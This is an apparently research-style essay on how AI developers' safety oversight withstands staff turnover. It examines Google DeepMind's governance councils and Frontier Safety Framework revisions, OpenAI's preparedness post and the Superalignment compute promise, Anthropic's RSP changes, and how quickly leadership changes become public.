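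OpenAI might not have intended any of these differences. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. If the new text makes SAG's review compulsory for releases and names the person who decides what else the group sees, the November wording will have been loose drafting. If it repeats "may", whoever holds Jain's post could decide how much SAG reviews.

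## Committee oversight at Google DeepMind and what turnover does to it

Google DeepMind spreads safety oversight across several committees, and its safety framework creates no post that one resignation could leave empty. However, Google publishes so little about these committees that outsiders might not notice if one stopped working. Several people on or connected to these committees changed jobs in 2026.

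### How a model reaches release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April and was still the newest version on the company's website in July. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no protections. In April the company also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

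A new Gemini model that is very good at hacking would go through roughly these steps before an outside release:

1. Staff run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, which they set a little below the critical level.
2. If the model passes the alert threshold, staff and experts work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, staff add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case (an argument, open to checking, that the severe risk is now acceptably low).
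4. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The release cannot go ahead until it does.
5. After the release, staff send any material change in the safety case back to the governance function.

In the fourth step, reviewers decide whether to give approval, and they have a lot of discretion. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access to the model, and whether competitors already offer the same ability with weaker protection. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

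The power also has limits. If the danger is that outsiders will misuse the model, the company does not need approval to use it internally or continue training it. If the model could speed up or automate AI research, "high-risk" internal uses, such as having it build Google's own security systems, also need approval. The governance function can also give a few trusted testers access to a model before the company has fully assessed its dangerous capabilities.

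Google DeepMind does not say which body serves as the framework's governance function. The most likely candidate is its Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases" according to Google's February *Progress Report* (2026). But Google has not publicly connected the two, and a different body may well decide on internal uses.

### What each committee does

Besides the Launch Review forum, Google has described three committees that deal with the risks of advanced AI. Dragan and colleagues described the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council in April 2025. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) added that the Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. The third, the AGI Futures Council, appears in Google's February report.

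| Body | Members | Chair | What it receives | What it can decide | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Not stated | Proposed launches of frontier models | Approves model releases | Not stated |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Not stated | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, as of March 2026 | Research, projects, collaborations, and ethics and safety assessments | Evaluates them against Google's AI principles and advises teams | Not stated |
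| AGI Safety Council | Not stated | Shane Legg, as of March 2026 | Analysis of extreme risks and best practices | Recommends safety measures | Not stated |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Not stated | Long-term questions about AGI | Makes recommendations | Alphabet's board and Google's management |

Google has named the leaders of its two advisory safety councils but nobody on the forum that approves releases, so the public would not know if the forum's chair resigned.

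The AGI Futures Council has the most senior members, but Google does not describe it as having any power to stop a model, whereas OpenAI's board can reverse a release. The council discusses technical safety and security, as well as scientific "moonshots", international standards and how to spread the benefits of AI. Some of its members sit on Alphabet's board, so it partly advises its own members. A director could use the council to ask about a worrying model.

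### The council names that disappeared

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, and their descriptions of who decides differ greatly. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that "we" would make a response plan once a model passed its tests for dangerous abilities, and named no committee.

Version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) was far more specific. It required response plans to be approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. On paper, the two DeepMind councils could therefore have had the power to approve plans, even though Dragan and colleagues gave them only advisory roles two months later. The AGI Safety Council also had to review the framework's implementation periodically.

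The names were gone seven months later, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0.

| Version | Who approves the response plan | Who decides on release | Who reviews how the company follows the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Bodies "such as" the three councils | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | AGI Safety Council |
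| 3.0 (September 2025) | No approval mentioned | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | No approval mentioned | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework added a three-sentence section called "Governance and Accountability". In it, Google DeepMind writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" governance structure and clearly allocated responsibilities, and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews include escalation procedures. The section does not name a committee or an officer, or describe where an escalated case would go. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes the new section and judges the update an improvement overall, but singles out the tracked levels and stronger security.

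The missing approval of response plans may matter more than the missing names. Under version 2.0, a plan could include pausing further development, so the councils might have had a say in a pause long before release. Under version 3.1, a plan can include changing the alert threshold if staff think the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This may be sensible when the original threshold was too low, but the change comes after the model has reached that threshold, and the framework no longer makes anyone responsible for approving the change.

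Over the same period, Google DeepMind began revealing less about who makes governance decisions but promised to make them in more cases. Version 2.0 of the framework required a decision only before a model's general release. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to external releases more broadly and to some internal uses.

A reasonable argument for the vaguer wording is that large companies often rename and merge committees. A rule that names a committee may need rewriting each time, while one that refers to "the appropriate governance function" would not. But if Google dissolved the Responsibility and Safety Council and gave its work to a single product manager, it could plausibly claim to be still following version 3.1. Version 2.0 left some room for this too, since "such as" made the councils examples, but Google would at least have had to explain why the examples no longer applied.

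### Who leads the councils now

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page still named Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, as leader of the AGI Safety Council, and there is no public sign that he has stepped down since.

The Responsibility and Safety Council is harder to track. Lila Ibrahim co-chaired it as Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, a job that also covered operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications and staff, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. Exame's *Progresso com responsabilidade* (2026) reported that she left that job in January 2026 after nearly eight years. She then became the company's first chief AI readiness officer, according to Fortune (2026).

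Two months later the company's website still called her "our COO" and co-chair of the council. The whole description may have been out of date, or only her title. Her new job involves anticipating what AI will be able to do and making sure her teams have studied the consequences, which would fit well with staying on as co-chair. But she may no longer manage the governance staff, in which case she would have less control over the work that comes to the council.

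King, the other co-chair, was a senior director in April 2025. By February 2026, when she and Laurie Richardson announced Google's report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), her title was vice president for responsibility. In late August 2026, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Google would move its responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into the global affairs organisation, which handles public policy and lobbying.

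The team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that King leads the team and says its work, access and headcount will stay the same. DIGITIMES reported that some employees worried the team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models.

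Google's April 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, supported moving such staff in the opposite direction. It announced that Responsible AI teams were moving from Google's research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". They were not necessarily the same people, but if being closer to the models helped those teams, Google should explain why the 2026 move away from them will do no harm.

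Outside DeepMind, the team no longer reports to the people who build Gemini, but its new home in global affairs has its own reason to prefer good news, because that department has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe. A move to internal audit, for example, would have made the team more independent. King's assurance about access is probably the most important, since a team that can still test early versions of a model can do most of its work from anywhere in the company.

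Google DeepMind's leadership also changed on 5 August 2026, when Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, the Gemini app and frontier research, and report to Pichai. Neither man's message mentions the safety councils or the Launch Review forum.

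Kavukcuoglu therefore runs the organisation whose forum approves Gemini releases, and is also responsible for getting Gemini released. Hassabis had much the same conflict of interest, but he had founded the company and won a Nobel Prize, so Pichai may have found it harder to overrule him. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Kavukcuoglu took over after the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch target and several leading researchers had gone to competitors.

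Google has announced some executives' new jobs, but it does not seem to have announced a change of chair at any of the four bodies. It is also unclear who is responsible for the framework as a whole. When version 2.0 came out, Tom Lue spoke for it as "general counsel and head of governance" in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). Google has not explained how that job related to the councils.

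### What a committee keeps when someone leaves

When an ordinary member leaves a committee, the others can usually continue immediately, without having to decide who is in charge. They know the previous cases, their next meeting is already scheduled, and they can explain to a new member why they sent a model back last year.

Written safety cases also help. A reviewer who joins Google DeepMind in March can read the argument that persuaded the committee in January and check whether it still holds for a newer model. But a safety case is meant to show that a release is acceptable, so it doesn't have to record that two members thought the tests were too easy and eventually gave way. Unless someone keeps minutes, the committee loses that information when the two members leave.

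The Launch Review forum is also more likely than the AGI Futures Council to keep meeting after turnover, because it must approve releases. If it stopped meeting, product teams could not launch anything and would complain within days. Nobody has the same urgent reason to complain if an advisory council misses a meeting, so it might be months before anyone at Google noticed that the AGI Futures Council had stopped discussing safety. But product teams only need the forum to meet and approve their launches, so they might not complain if its reviews became less thorough.

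A committee can also lose most of its ability to find problems while nearly all its seats are still filled. Suppose two committees of seven review a safety case with one serious flaw. On the balanced committee, each member has a 16% chance of spotting it. On the other, a security expert has a 60% chance and the other six members have a 5% chance each. If members spot flaws independently, both committees have about a 70% chance of finding the flaw.

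If each committee loses one member, and the lopsided one loses its expert, the balanced committee still finds the flaw 65% of the time (1 − 0.84⁶), but the lopsided one finds it only 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Replacing the expert with another non-expert raises this to only 30%. The earlier quorum arithmetic doesn't show this difference because it counts every member equally.

We can't tell which of the two committees Google DeepMind's councils resemble, because Google has not published their members. Legg is the AGI Safety Council's technical leader, and the council may have several others who could replace him. If it doesn't, it depends on him almost as much as a company with a single safety officer depends on that officer.

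Losing a chair can also change which projects a committee reviews. The Responsibility and Safety Council advises teams on Google DeepMind's "highest impact work", so someone has to choose which projects count. If teams propose 40 projects in a quarter and the council has time for ten, the person who picks the ten largely determines what the council can object to. A new chair might choose well-known products over a more dangerous but obscure training project, and the members would not know what they had missed, even with all of them present.

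Having two chairs is a sensible protection against losing one. If Ibrahim gave up her seat in January 2026, King could continue with the same agenda. But King's team was due to leave DeepMind about eight months later, so one reorganisation could affect both the remaining chair and many of the people who prepare the evidence.

### The case for and against committees

Critics often complain that when a committee makes a mistake, nobody is to blame. If the Launch Review forum approved a model that later helped an attacker shut down a hospital, each member could point out that the others had agreed. Google DeepMind says it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but an outsider couldn't tell from that whose decision it was.

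A committee can have a chair who answers for its decisions, and it can record how each member voted. Google may do both internally. But when a committee's membership is secret, its chair answers only to people inside the company, who may share the same interest in releasing the model.

A related complaint is that committees publish little. Google's defenders can reply that the company publishes its evidence, which is more useful than minutes. When Google launched Gemini 3, it released a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside testers such as Apollo Research. An expert can read the results and disagree with Google's conclusion without knowing who reached it.

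This reply is good on the science but weaker on turnover, because a report that explains why "we" judged a model safe doesn't show how many people reviewed it, how experienced they were, or how long they deliberated.

Executives also chair or co-chair some of these councils, with the same mix of influence and conflicting goals as other holders of combined posts.

Committees still have one large advantage over a single officer: a chief executive who wants a different decision may have to replace several people instead of one. If a committee of seven decides by majority and all seven members oppose him, he would have to replace four. Four removals are harder to explain than one, and the remaining members can warn the board or the press.

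But that protection depends on people noticing. If Google replaced four members of an undisclosed committee during a reorganisation, staff who worked with them would know, but outsiders might read only that the company had "streamlined" its reviews. A chief executive could also keep the members and send difficult cases to a different committee, which Google DeepMind's current wording would allow.

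A committee copes better than a single officer with ordinary turnover, such as retirements, illness and new jobs. It is not clearly better at resisting a chief executive who wants to weaken it, unless its membership and its right to review releases are public. Google DeepMind has a structure that can handle turnover, but it has given outsiders little reason to believe that the structure could also withstand pressure from a chief executive.

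### Why outsiders see no disruption

Nobody outside Google has reported that a departure caused a safety council to stop meeting or a model to go unreviewed, mainly because Google discloses too little for outsiders to see such a failure. The public knows the names of three people who have led two advisory councils, but not the attendance, votes or objections at any of the four bodies.

A dramatic collapse of one of the councils would probably have leaked, since employees' worries about the responsibility team's move reached the press before the move happened. New versions of the framework have also kept appearing every seven to nine months, and version 3.1 came out about three months after Ibrahim changed jobs. This is some evidence that the routine work continues, but little evidence that reviewers ask hard questions, and the people who draft the framework may not sit on the councils.

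Long-serving leaders probably also explain some of the stability at Google DeepMind. Legg has been there since the beginning, Kavukcuoglu has been there for over 13 years, and Ibrahim was chief operating officer for nearly eight. OpenAI's preparedness post has changed hands often enough to show what happens when a head leaves. The AGI Safety Council may never have had to replace its leader, in which case its stability so far is not evidence that it could.

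Google could test how much the AGI Safety Council depends on Legg without waiting for him to leave. He presumably misses some meetings because of travel or illness, so Google could compare how many serious concerns the council raises with and without him. If the numbers are similar, the council probably doesn't depend on him much, but if it raises almost no concerns when he is away, it works more like a single officer than a committee. The comparison would need to cover similar models, since the council might hold its hardest cases until he can attend.

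Google could also use the changes of 2026 to test whether its oversight depends on who runs it. It could compare the Launch Review forum's decisions before and after Hassabis handed over to Kavukcuoglu in August, and the Responsibility and Safety Council's work before and after King's team moved. A stable process should delay or restrict similar models about equally often under both arrangements. If, for example, the forum sent back six of the last 20 launches before the handover and none of the first 20 after it, either the models became much safer or the reviewers became easier to satisfy. An outside expert with access to the safety cases could probably tell which had happened.

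Outsiders could begin to assess the effects of turnover with only a dated list of members and chairs and a count of meetings. The list would show how much turnover there has been, and the count would show whether the councils kept meeting during that turnover. Neither would reveal anything about how Gemini works, so commercial secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them.

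## Formal authority and the informal influence of individuals

A new safety officer gets her predecessor's title and written duties, but not the chief executive's habit of calling him before a launch. If her predecessor's opinion used to settle most arguments, she may have much less influence than he did.

Economists call the right to decide *formal authority* and actual control over a decision *real authority*. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model of how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

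### A model of who really decides

The model has a boss, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who investigates and makes proposals. At an AI company, these could be the chief executive and the safety lead. They must choose among options that look alike at first, such as different ways of protecting a new AI system from misuse. The chief executive learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the safety lead does so with probability *e*.

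If the chief executive finds out, he picks the option he likes best, whatever she proposes. If only the safety lead finds out, she proposes her favourite and he accepts it, because he would otherwise be guessing. Her proposal therefore prevails with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the chief executive works out the answer himself 30% of the time and otherwise defers to the safety lead if the lead has worked it out. A veteran lead who works it out 60% of the time would prevail in 42% of decisions (0.7 × 0.6), while a newcomer who works it out 20% of the time would prevail in 14%. The percentages are invented, but they show how a successor with the same title and the same boss could have a third of the veteran's influence.

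Outsiders would probably see a smaller relative difference, because even without the safety lead's influence, the chief executive sometimes chooses the option she prefers. If the chief executive and the safety lead want the same thing half the time, this adds 15 percentage points for either woman. The veteran then gets the outcome she wants 57% of the time and the newcomer 29%.

A stronger charter would help the newcomer less than doubling her knowledge. If she had the right to decide, her own judgment would settle 20% of decisions instead of 14%. But she would follow his suggestion when he knew the answer and she didn't, which would happen 24% of the time (0.8 × 0.3). If she instead kept her limited rights and doubled her knowledge, her judgment would settle 28% of decisions.

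The charter may still help her indirectly. Aghion and Tirole find that people with the right to decide investigate more, because nobody can overrule them and waste their work.

### What the model assumes

Aghion and Tirole assume that each person learns either everything or nothing about the options, but real people learn part of the answer. The formula also treats the two investigations as independent, although people often rely on the same test results.

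The formula also depends on the chief executive accepting a proposal he can't evaluate. In the model, he accepts it because even the subordinate's favourite option leaves him no worse off than doing nothing. This is plausible for a choice between two kinds of safeguard, but much less so when the safety lead wants to delay a launch, because launching on schedule is an attractive alternative and the chief executive knows roughly how much money it would bring in.

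When a decision-maker accepts some proposals without verifying them, the proposer's reputation matters as well as her knowledge. If he accepts 90% of the veteran's unverified proposals but only half of her successor's, the veteran prevails 38% of the time and the successor 7%. The successor therefore has less than a fifth of the veteran's influence.

The simple calculation also fixes the chief executive's chance of knowing the answer at 30%. In the full model, he investigates more when his subordinate is less likely to bring him something useful. If the two still agree half the time, and each extra bit of knowledge takes him steadily more effort, he would learn the answer about 39% of the time with the newcomer as his subordinate. Her share would fall from 14% to 12%.

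But a busy chief executive may not be able to make up for a newcomer's inexperience. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates have more real authority when their bosses are overloaded or decisions are urgent. If the chief executive learned the answer only 10% of the time, the veteran would prevail in 54% of decisions and the newcomer in 18%. Both would gain influence, but in 72% of decisions involving the newcomer, neither she nor the chief executive would know the answer. In the model, nothing goes ahead in that case, but an AI company may already have scheduled the launch.

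OpenAI may often be closer to the newcomer's case, since its Heads of Preparedness have had little time to become veterans.

### Where informal influence comes from

A safety lead's real authority can come from several sources besides knowledge, and a successor inherits some of them more easily than others.

| Source of influence | How it helps | What a successor inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Founder status | A public break with a founder would embarrass the company | Nothing, unless she is a founder too |
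| Technical reputation | The chief executive accepts advice that he can't check | Little at first, though she can earn it |
| Control of staff or computing power | She can run a test or fix a problem without asking | Most of it, if the company leaves the budget alone |
| Access to the chief executive | She hears of plans early and can object before he has committed himself | Perhaps the meetings, but not the trust |
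| A credible threat to resign | Ignoring her could cost the company more than the delay she wants | Only as much as the company would miss her |

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how strong a threat to resign can be. The board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees had no formal say in who ran the company, but nearly 800 of them signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and he was back five days after his dismissal, as Engadget recounts.

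A single safety lead can rarely threaten anything on that scale. She also loses most of her leverage once she resigns, apart from what she can say in public. If the next launch goes smoothly without her, the company will take her successor's threats less seriously.

Control of staff and computing power is the easiest of the five sources to hand over, because a company can write an amount into a budget. OpenAI once promised its safety researchers a share of its computing power, but left the details open.

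### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to research ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" over the next four years.

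OpenAI's Superalignment team never came close to getting the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The team received a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

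One source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years, with most of the computing power arriving in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI would have owed the team very little by May 2024, when it closed the team after about ten months.

Whether a promise this loose is kept depends largely on the influence of the person who argues for it. Sutskever had a lot of influence until November 2023, when he voted as a board member to fire Altman. He soon said he regretted the vote, but he lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he remained an employee until May 2024. Kahn's sources said Sutskever played no part in directing the team during those months, and that it had lost the only member with enough "political capital" to win computing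 power.

In the six months after the failed dismissal, the team still existed, the promise still stood and Leike was still one of the team's leaders, but his co-leader no longer had any standing with management. Five of the sources said that the problems with computing power got worse. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team still published research in December 2023 on how a weaker AI model could control a stronger one.

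This evidence warrants caution. One source said that the shortage had plagued the team from the beginning, so even Sutskever may never have had enough influence to get the promised amount. He also lost his standing in unusual circumstances, after trying to remove the chief executive. Managers might have been less generous to his team for that reason, and a founder who retired on good terms might leave his team in a stronger position. The sources also knew the team's work and may have sympathised with it.

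Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of their team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team into its wider research.

There seems to be no public evidence that another group took over the 20%. More than three of the four years remained, but the team that could have claimed the computing power no longer existed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI may therefore have spent the computing power on other safety work, but outsiders can't tell without a published figure.

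Safety was not in Murati's title, but she often had to settle arguments between OpenAI's safety researchers and commercial staff, according to Fortune (2024). About half of the company's safety-focused staff left in the few months to August 2024, and Murati left soon after.

She helped refuse the chips, which shows that an influential executive doesn't always side with the safety team. But when she left, the researchers lost someone who knew both groups and was used to hearing them out. A new chief technology officer would take over her department, but would still have to persuade both groups to bring their arguments to him.

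### An adviser who rewrote Anthropic's policy

Someone without a safety oversight post can also reshape the rules that the safety officer must follow. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky was an adviser who reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and had no formal right to propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the changes in version 3.0 for about a year and "led the way in developing the new RSP". Williams and Freund also credit him with leading the work, though they may be relying on his account.

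Karnofsky's influence had several sources. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop and promote the basic idea of responsible scaling policies. About a year after Anthropic adopted its own, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main task, whereas Jared Kaplan, the responsible scaling officer, was also chief science officer. Karnofsky probably knew more than anyone else about how the old policy worked in practice. He had unusual access to Anthropic's leaders because he is married to the company's president.

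He thought the old policy used one list of thresholds and safeguards for too many purposes: recommending what the whole industry should do, providing a basis for assessing risk in public, and pressing Anthropic's staff to finish their protections on time. Version 3.0 separates these into industry-wide recommendations, Risk Reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's public safety goals.

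Karnofsky says the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He therefore helped remove a rule that would have limited the people with authority to approve or block a release, although as an adviser he had no such authority himself.

This may overstate Karnofsky's influence. He may have persuaded the company's leaders, or they may have already wanted the change and asked him to write the proposal. Kaplan, who defended the new version in public, may not have needed much persuading. But Karnofsky writes that he wishes the change had been "a lot faster", which suggests that he met some resistance or had to wait for others to decide. An early draft that the leaders rejected and later accepted would be better evidence of his influence, but Anthropic has not published one.

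If Karnofsky leaves, his successor will be able to work from his long published explanation of what he thinks succeeded and failed under the old policy, but won't have his history with METR or his access to the company's leaders.

### The case for champions

A safety champion is someone who pushes for safety out of conviction, whatever their formal role. Some people would say that champions achieve more than any charter can, because a charter can't cover every problem or make busy colleagues care about safety.

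Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's work to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Engineers had to build filters into the company's production systems and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests set off the filters, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade partner companies to run the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The RSO met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work, and Karnofsky advised on many of their questions, but a list of the RSO's duties would cover very little of this.

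Formal rules can also hinder a champion. Karnofsky warns that the work these rules create often falls on the most safety-minded employees, who then have less time for problems they consider more important. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He worries that Anthropic's policy led the company to concentrate on preventing theft of its models and put too little effort into less glamorous security improvements.

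Once a company appoints a safety officer, everyone else may start to treat safety as her job. Suppose ten engineers work on a model with a serious flaw, and each has a 10% chance of noticing it. If they notice flaws independently, the chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The company then appoints an officer who has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and the engineers relax, so that each now has only a 5% chance. The chance that someone finds it rises to 70%, which looks like a small improvement. But if the officer resigns and the engineers stay relaxed, the chance drops to 40%, well below the 65% before she was appointed.

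The chief executive may also investigate less, because in Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who gives a subordinate the right to decide has less reason to do so. If investigating is as hard as before and the veteran still learns the answer 60% of the time, the chief executive's chance of learning it would fall from 30% to about 17%. When the veteran left, the chief executive would know less about safety than if he had never delegated.

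These are reasons to expect the problem, but they don't show that it has happened at an AI company. Neither Karnofsky nor Aghion and Tirole measured whether colleagues become less careful after a company appoints a safety officer.

Karnofsky's example also supports the case for written rules. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. The policy made the goal public and showed that the company's leaders supported it, which helped when he and Kaplan needed work from other departments. He has also seen staff object to changes in the filters because the company would have to explain them in its next report on safeguards, an objection that even a new employee can make.

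Superalignment had more powerful champions but a much vaguer rule. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. A similar minimum at OpenAI, such as 5% of computing power every quarter, would have given Leike a number to point to after Sutskever lost his influence. Managers could still have refused, but they would have had to break a clear promise. Karnofsky would probably reply that a fixed amount can turn out to be wrong. A team might have to spend computing power on experiments that no longer matter while a more urgent problem goes without. This risk is a better reason to review the amount regularly than to leave it undefined.

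Relying on champions has another drawback, which follows from what Aghion and Tirole show about sharing information. A safety lead can make it easier for the chief executive to investigate by telling him what she already knows, but he will then decide for himself more often. In the model, she gains by sharing only if the chance that they agree is higher than her own chance of finding the answer. If they agree half the time, the newcomer, who has a 20% chance of finding the answer, gains by sharing, but the veteran, who has a 60% chance, loses influence.

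The veteran therefore has a reason to keep her knowledge to herself, although hers is the knowledge the company most needs to preserve. A champion who cares what happens after she leaves also has a strong reason to share her knowledge, but the model does not include this reason.

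## How the public learns who holds a safety role

Outsiders can't ask whether a safety officer's successor has the same influence until they know the officer has left. AI developers announce some changes on the day they happen. Others become public weeks later, because an employee posts about his new job or a journalist asks about the change.

### Candela's three weeks

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left OpenAI's preparedness post around 24 March 2025, and the first public sign was his LinkedIn post on 14 April. The delay was about 21 days, or 22 for people who learned of it from Obsolete. The March date is based on the phrase "three weeks ago", which people use loosely, so the delay could have been a few days shorter or longer.

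Candela wrote about returning to code after 11 years but did not say who had taken over his work. Obsolete had to ask OpenAI, which disclosed another change in its answer: Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for two months. Her appointment took nearly three times as long to become public as Candela's exit. The revised Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published shortly after Obsolete's enquiry, describes SAG's work but does not list its members.

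The spokesperson also said that Candela would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". Three weeks after he left, OpenAI either had not decided what his remaining role would be or had not told the spokesperson.

A delay in announcing a change matters most if the company makes an important decision in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on the day of Candela's post, and o3 and o4-mini two days later. Its staff probably did much of the final testing of these models while outsiders still thought he was in charge, and a researcher with doubts about the tests would have written to the wrong person.

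Suppose a company launches a major model every eight weeks and its safety staff leave at random times. If the public learns of a departure six days late, there is an 11% chance (6/56) that a launch happens during the delay. The chance rises to 38% (3/8) for a three-week delay, and a two-month delay is certain to include at least one launch.

### Announcements, advertisements and leaks

Other changes reached the public in different ways, some of them much faster.

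| Change | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan becomes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), by October 2024 | Company announcement | Unknown, probably short |
| Agarwal starts leading SAG, about February 2025 | Spokesperson's answer to a journalist | About two months |
| Candela leaves the preparedness post, March 2025 | His LinkedIn post | About 21 days |
| Dylan Scandinaro becomes Head of Preparedness, February 2026 | Post by Sam Altman | None apparent |
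| OpenAI divides preparedness work among senior staff, end of July 2026 (OpenAI disputes part of the account) | Financial Times report | About 17 days |
| Google's responsibility team leaves DeepMind, September 2026 | Press report before the move | None; the news came early |

Anthropic's October 2024 announcement is the best of these because it named both Kaplan and his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, alongside the new version of the policy. We can't calculate the delay because the date of McCandlish's last day in the post doesn't seem to be public.

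Someone who relied on Anthropic's log of policy changes would have missed the handover. The long entry for 15 October 2024 describes planned security measures in detail, including fake model files meant to catch thieves, but doesn't mention the new Responsible Scaling Officer. The log records changes to the policy's text, which doesn't name the officer.

Companies seem quicker to announce arrivals than departures. When Anthropic introduced Ben Bernanke as a trustee, it described his career at the Federal Reserve and Princeton. When Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026, the company's president praised his record in a statement reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Obsolete complains that OpenAI made no public announcement when it removed Aleksander Madry from the preparedness post in 2024. Altman did post about that change,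 so the complaint may be that he only confirmed what The Information had reported. These few cases can't establish a pattern, but companies have an obvious incentive to publicize a distinguished new trustee, who reassures people, more than an empty safety post, which worries them.

Job advertisements reveal empty posts, but often late. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness 278 days after Candela left. Outsiders also can't learn from an advertisement who is doing the work in the meantime or, as with Anthropic's Head of Responsible Scaling, whether the company ever hires anyone.

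Leaks can be faster and more candid. Staff at Google talked to the press before their team moved, and Mark Chen's leaked memo gave OpenAI's reasons for putting safety under research. But a journalist may have only part of the story. The contested press report about the Preparedness team still led to new information, because OpenAI replied by naming Saachi Jain as the executive to whom the research leads report. Constantin notes that the company had not named her in that role before.

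Governments also collect voluntary reports, which describe processes more than people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes developers' answers to a questionnaire based on a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. In its answers on identifying risks, Google (2025) wrote that outside testers' results go to "the internal team and governance groups". That part of the questionnaire covers how the company finds and measures risks, but not who is responsible for doing so.

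### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that includes "internal governance practices" for putting it into effect. The law does not require a safety officer, so a company could comply by describing a committee or a chain of approvals without naming anyone.

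If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Appointing a new person to an existing post doesn't change the text, and abolishing a post might change it only if the framework mentions the post. If OpenAI abolished the post of Head of Preparedness in July 2026 and didn't change its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it probably had nothing to report under this rule. If it deleted the framework's one mention of the title, it could argue that the change was too small to be material.

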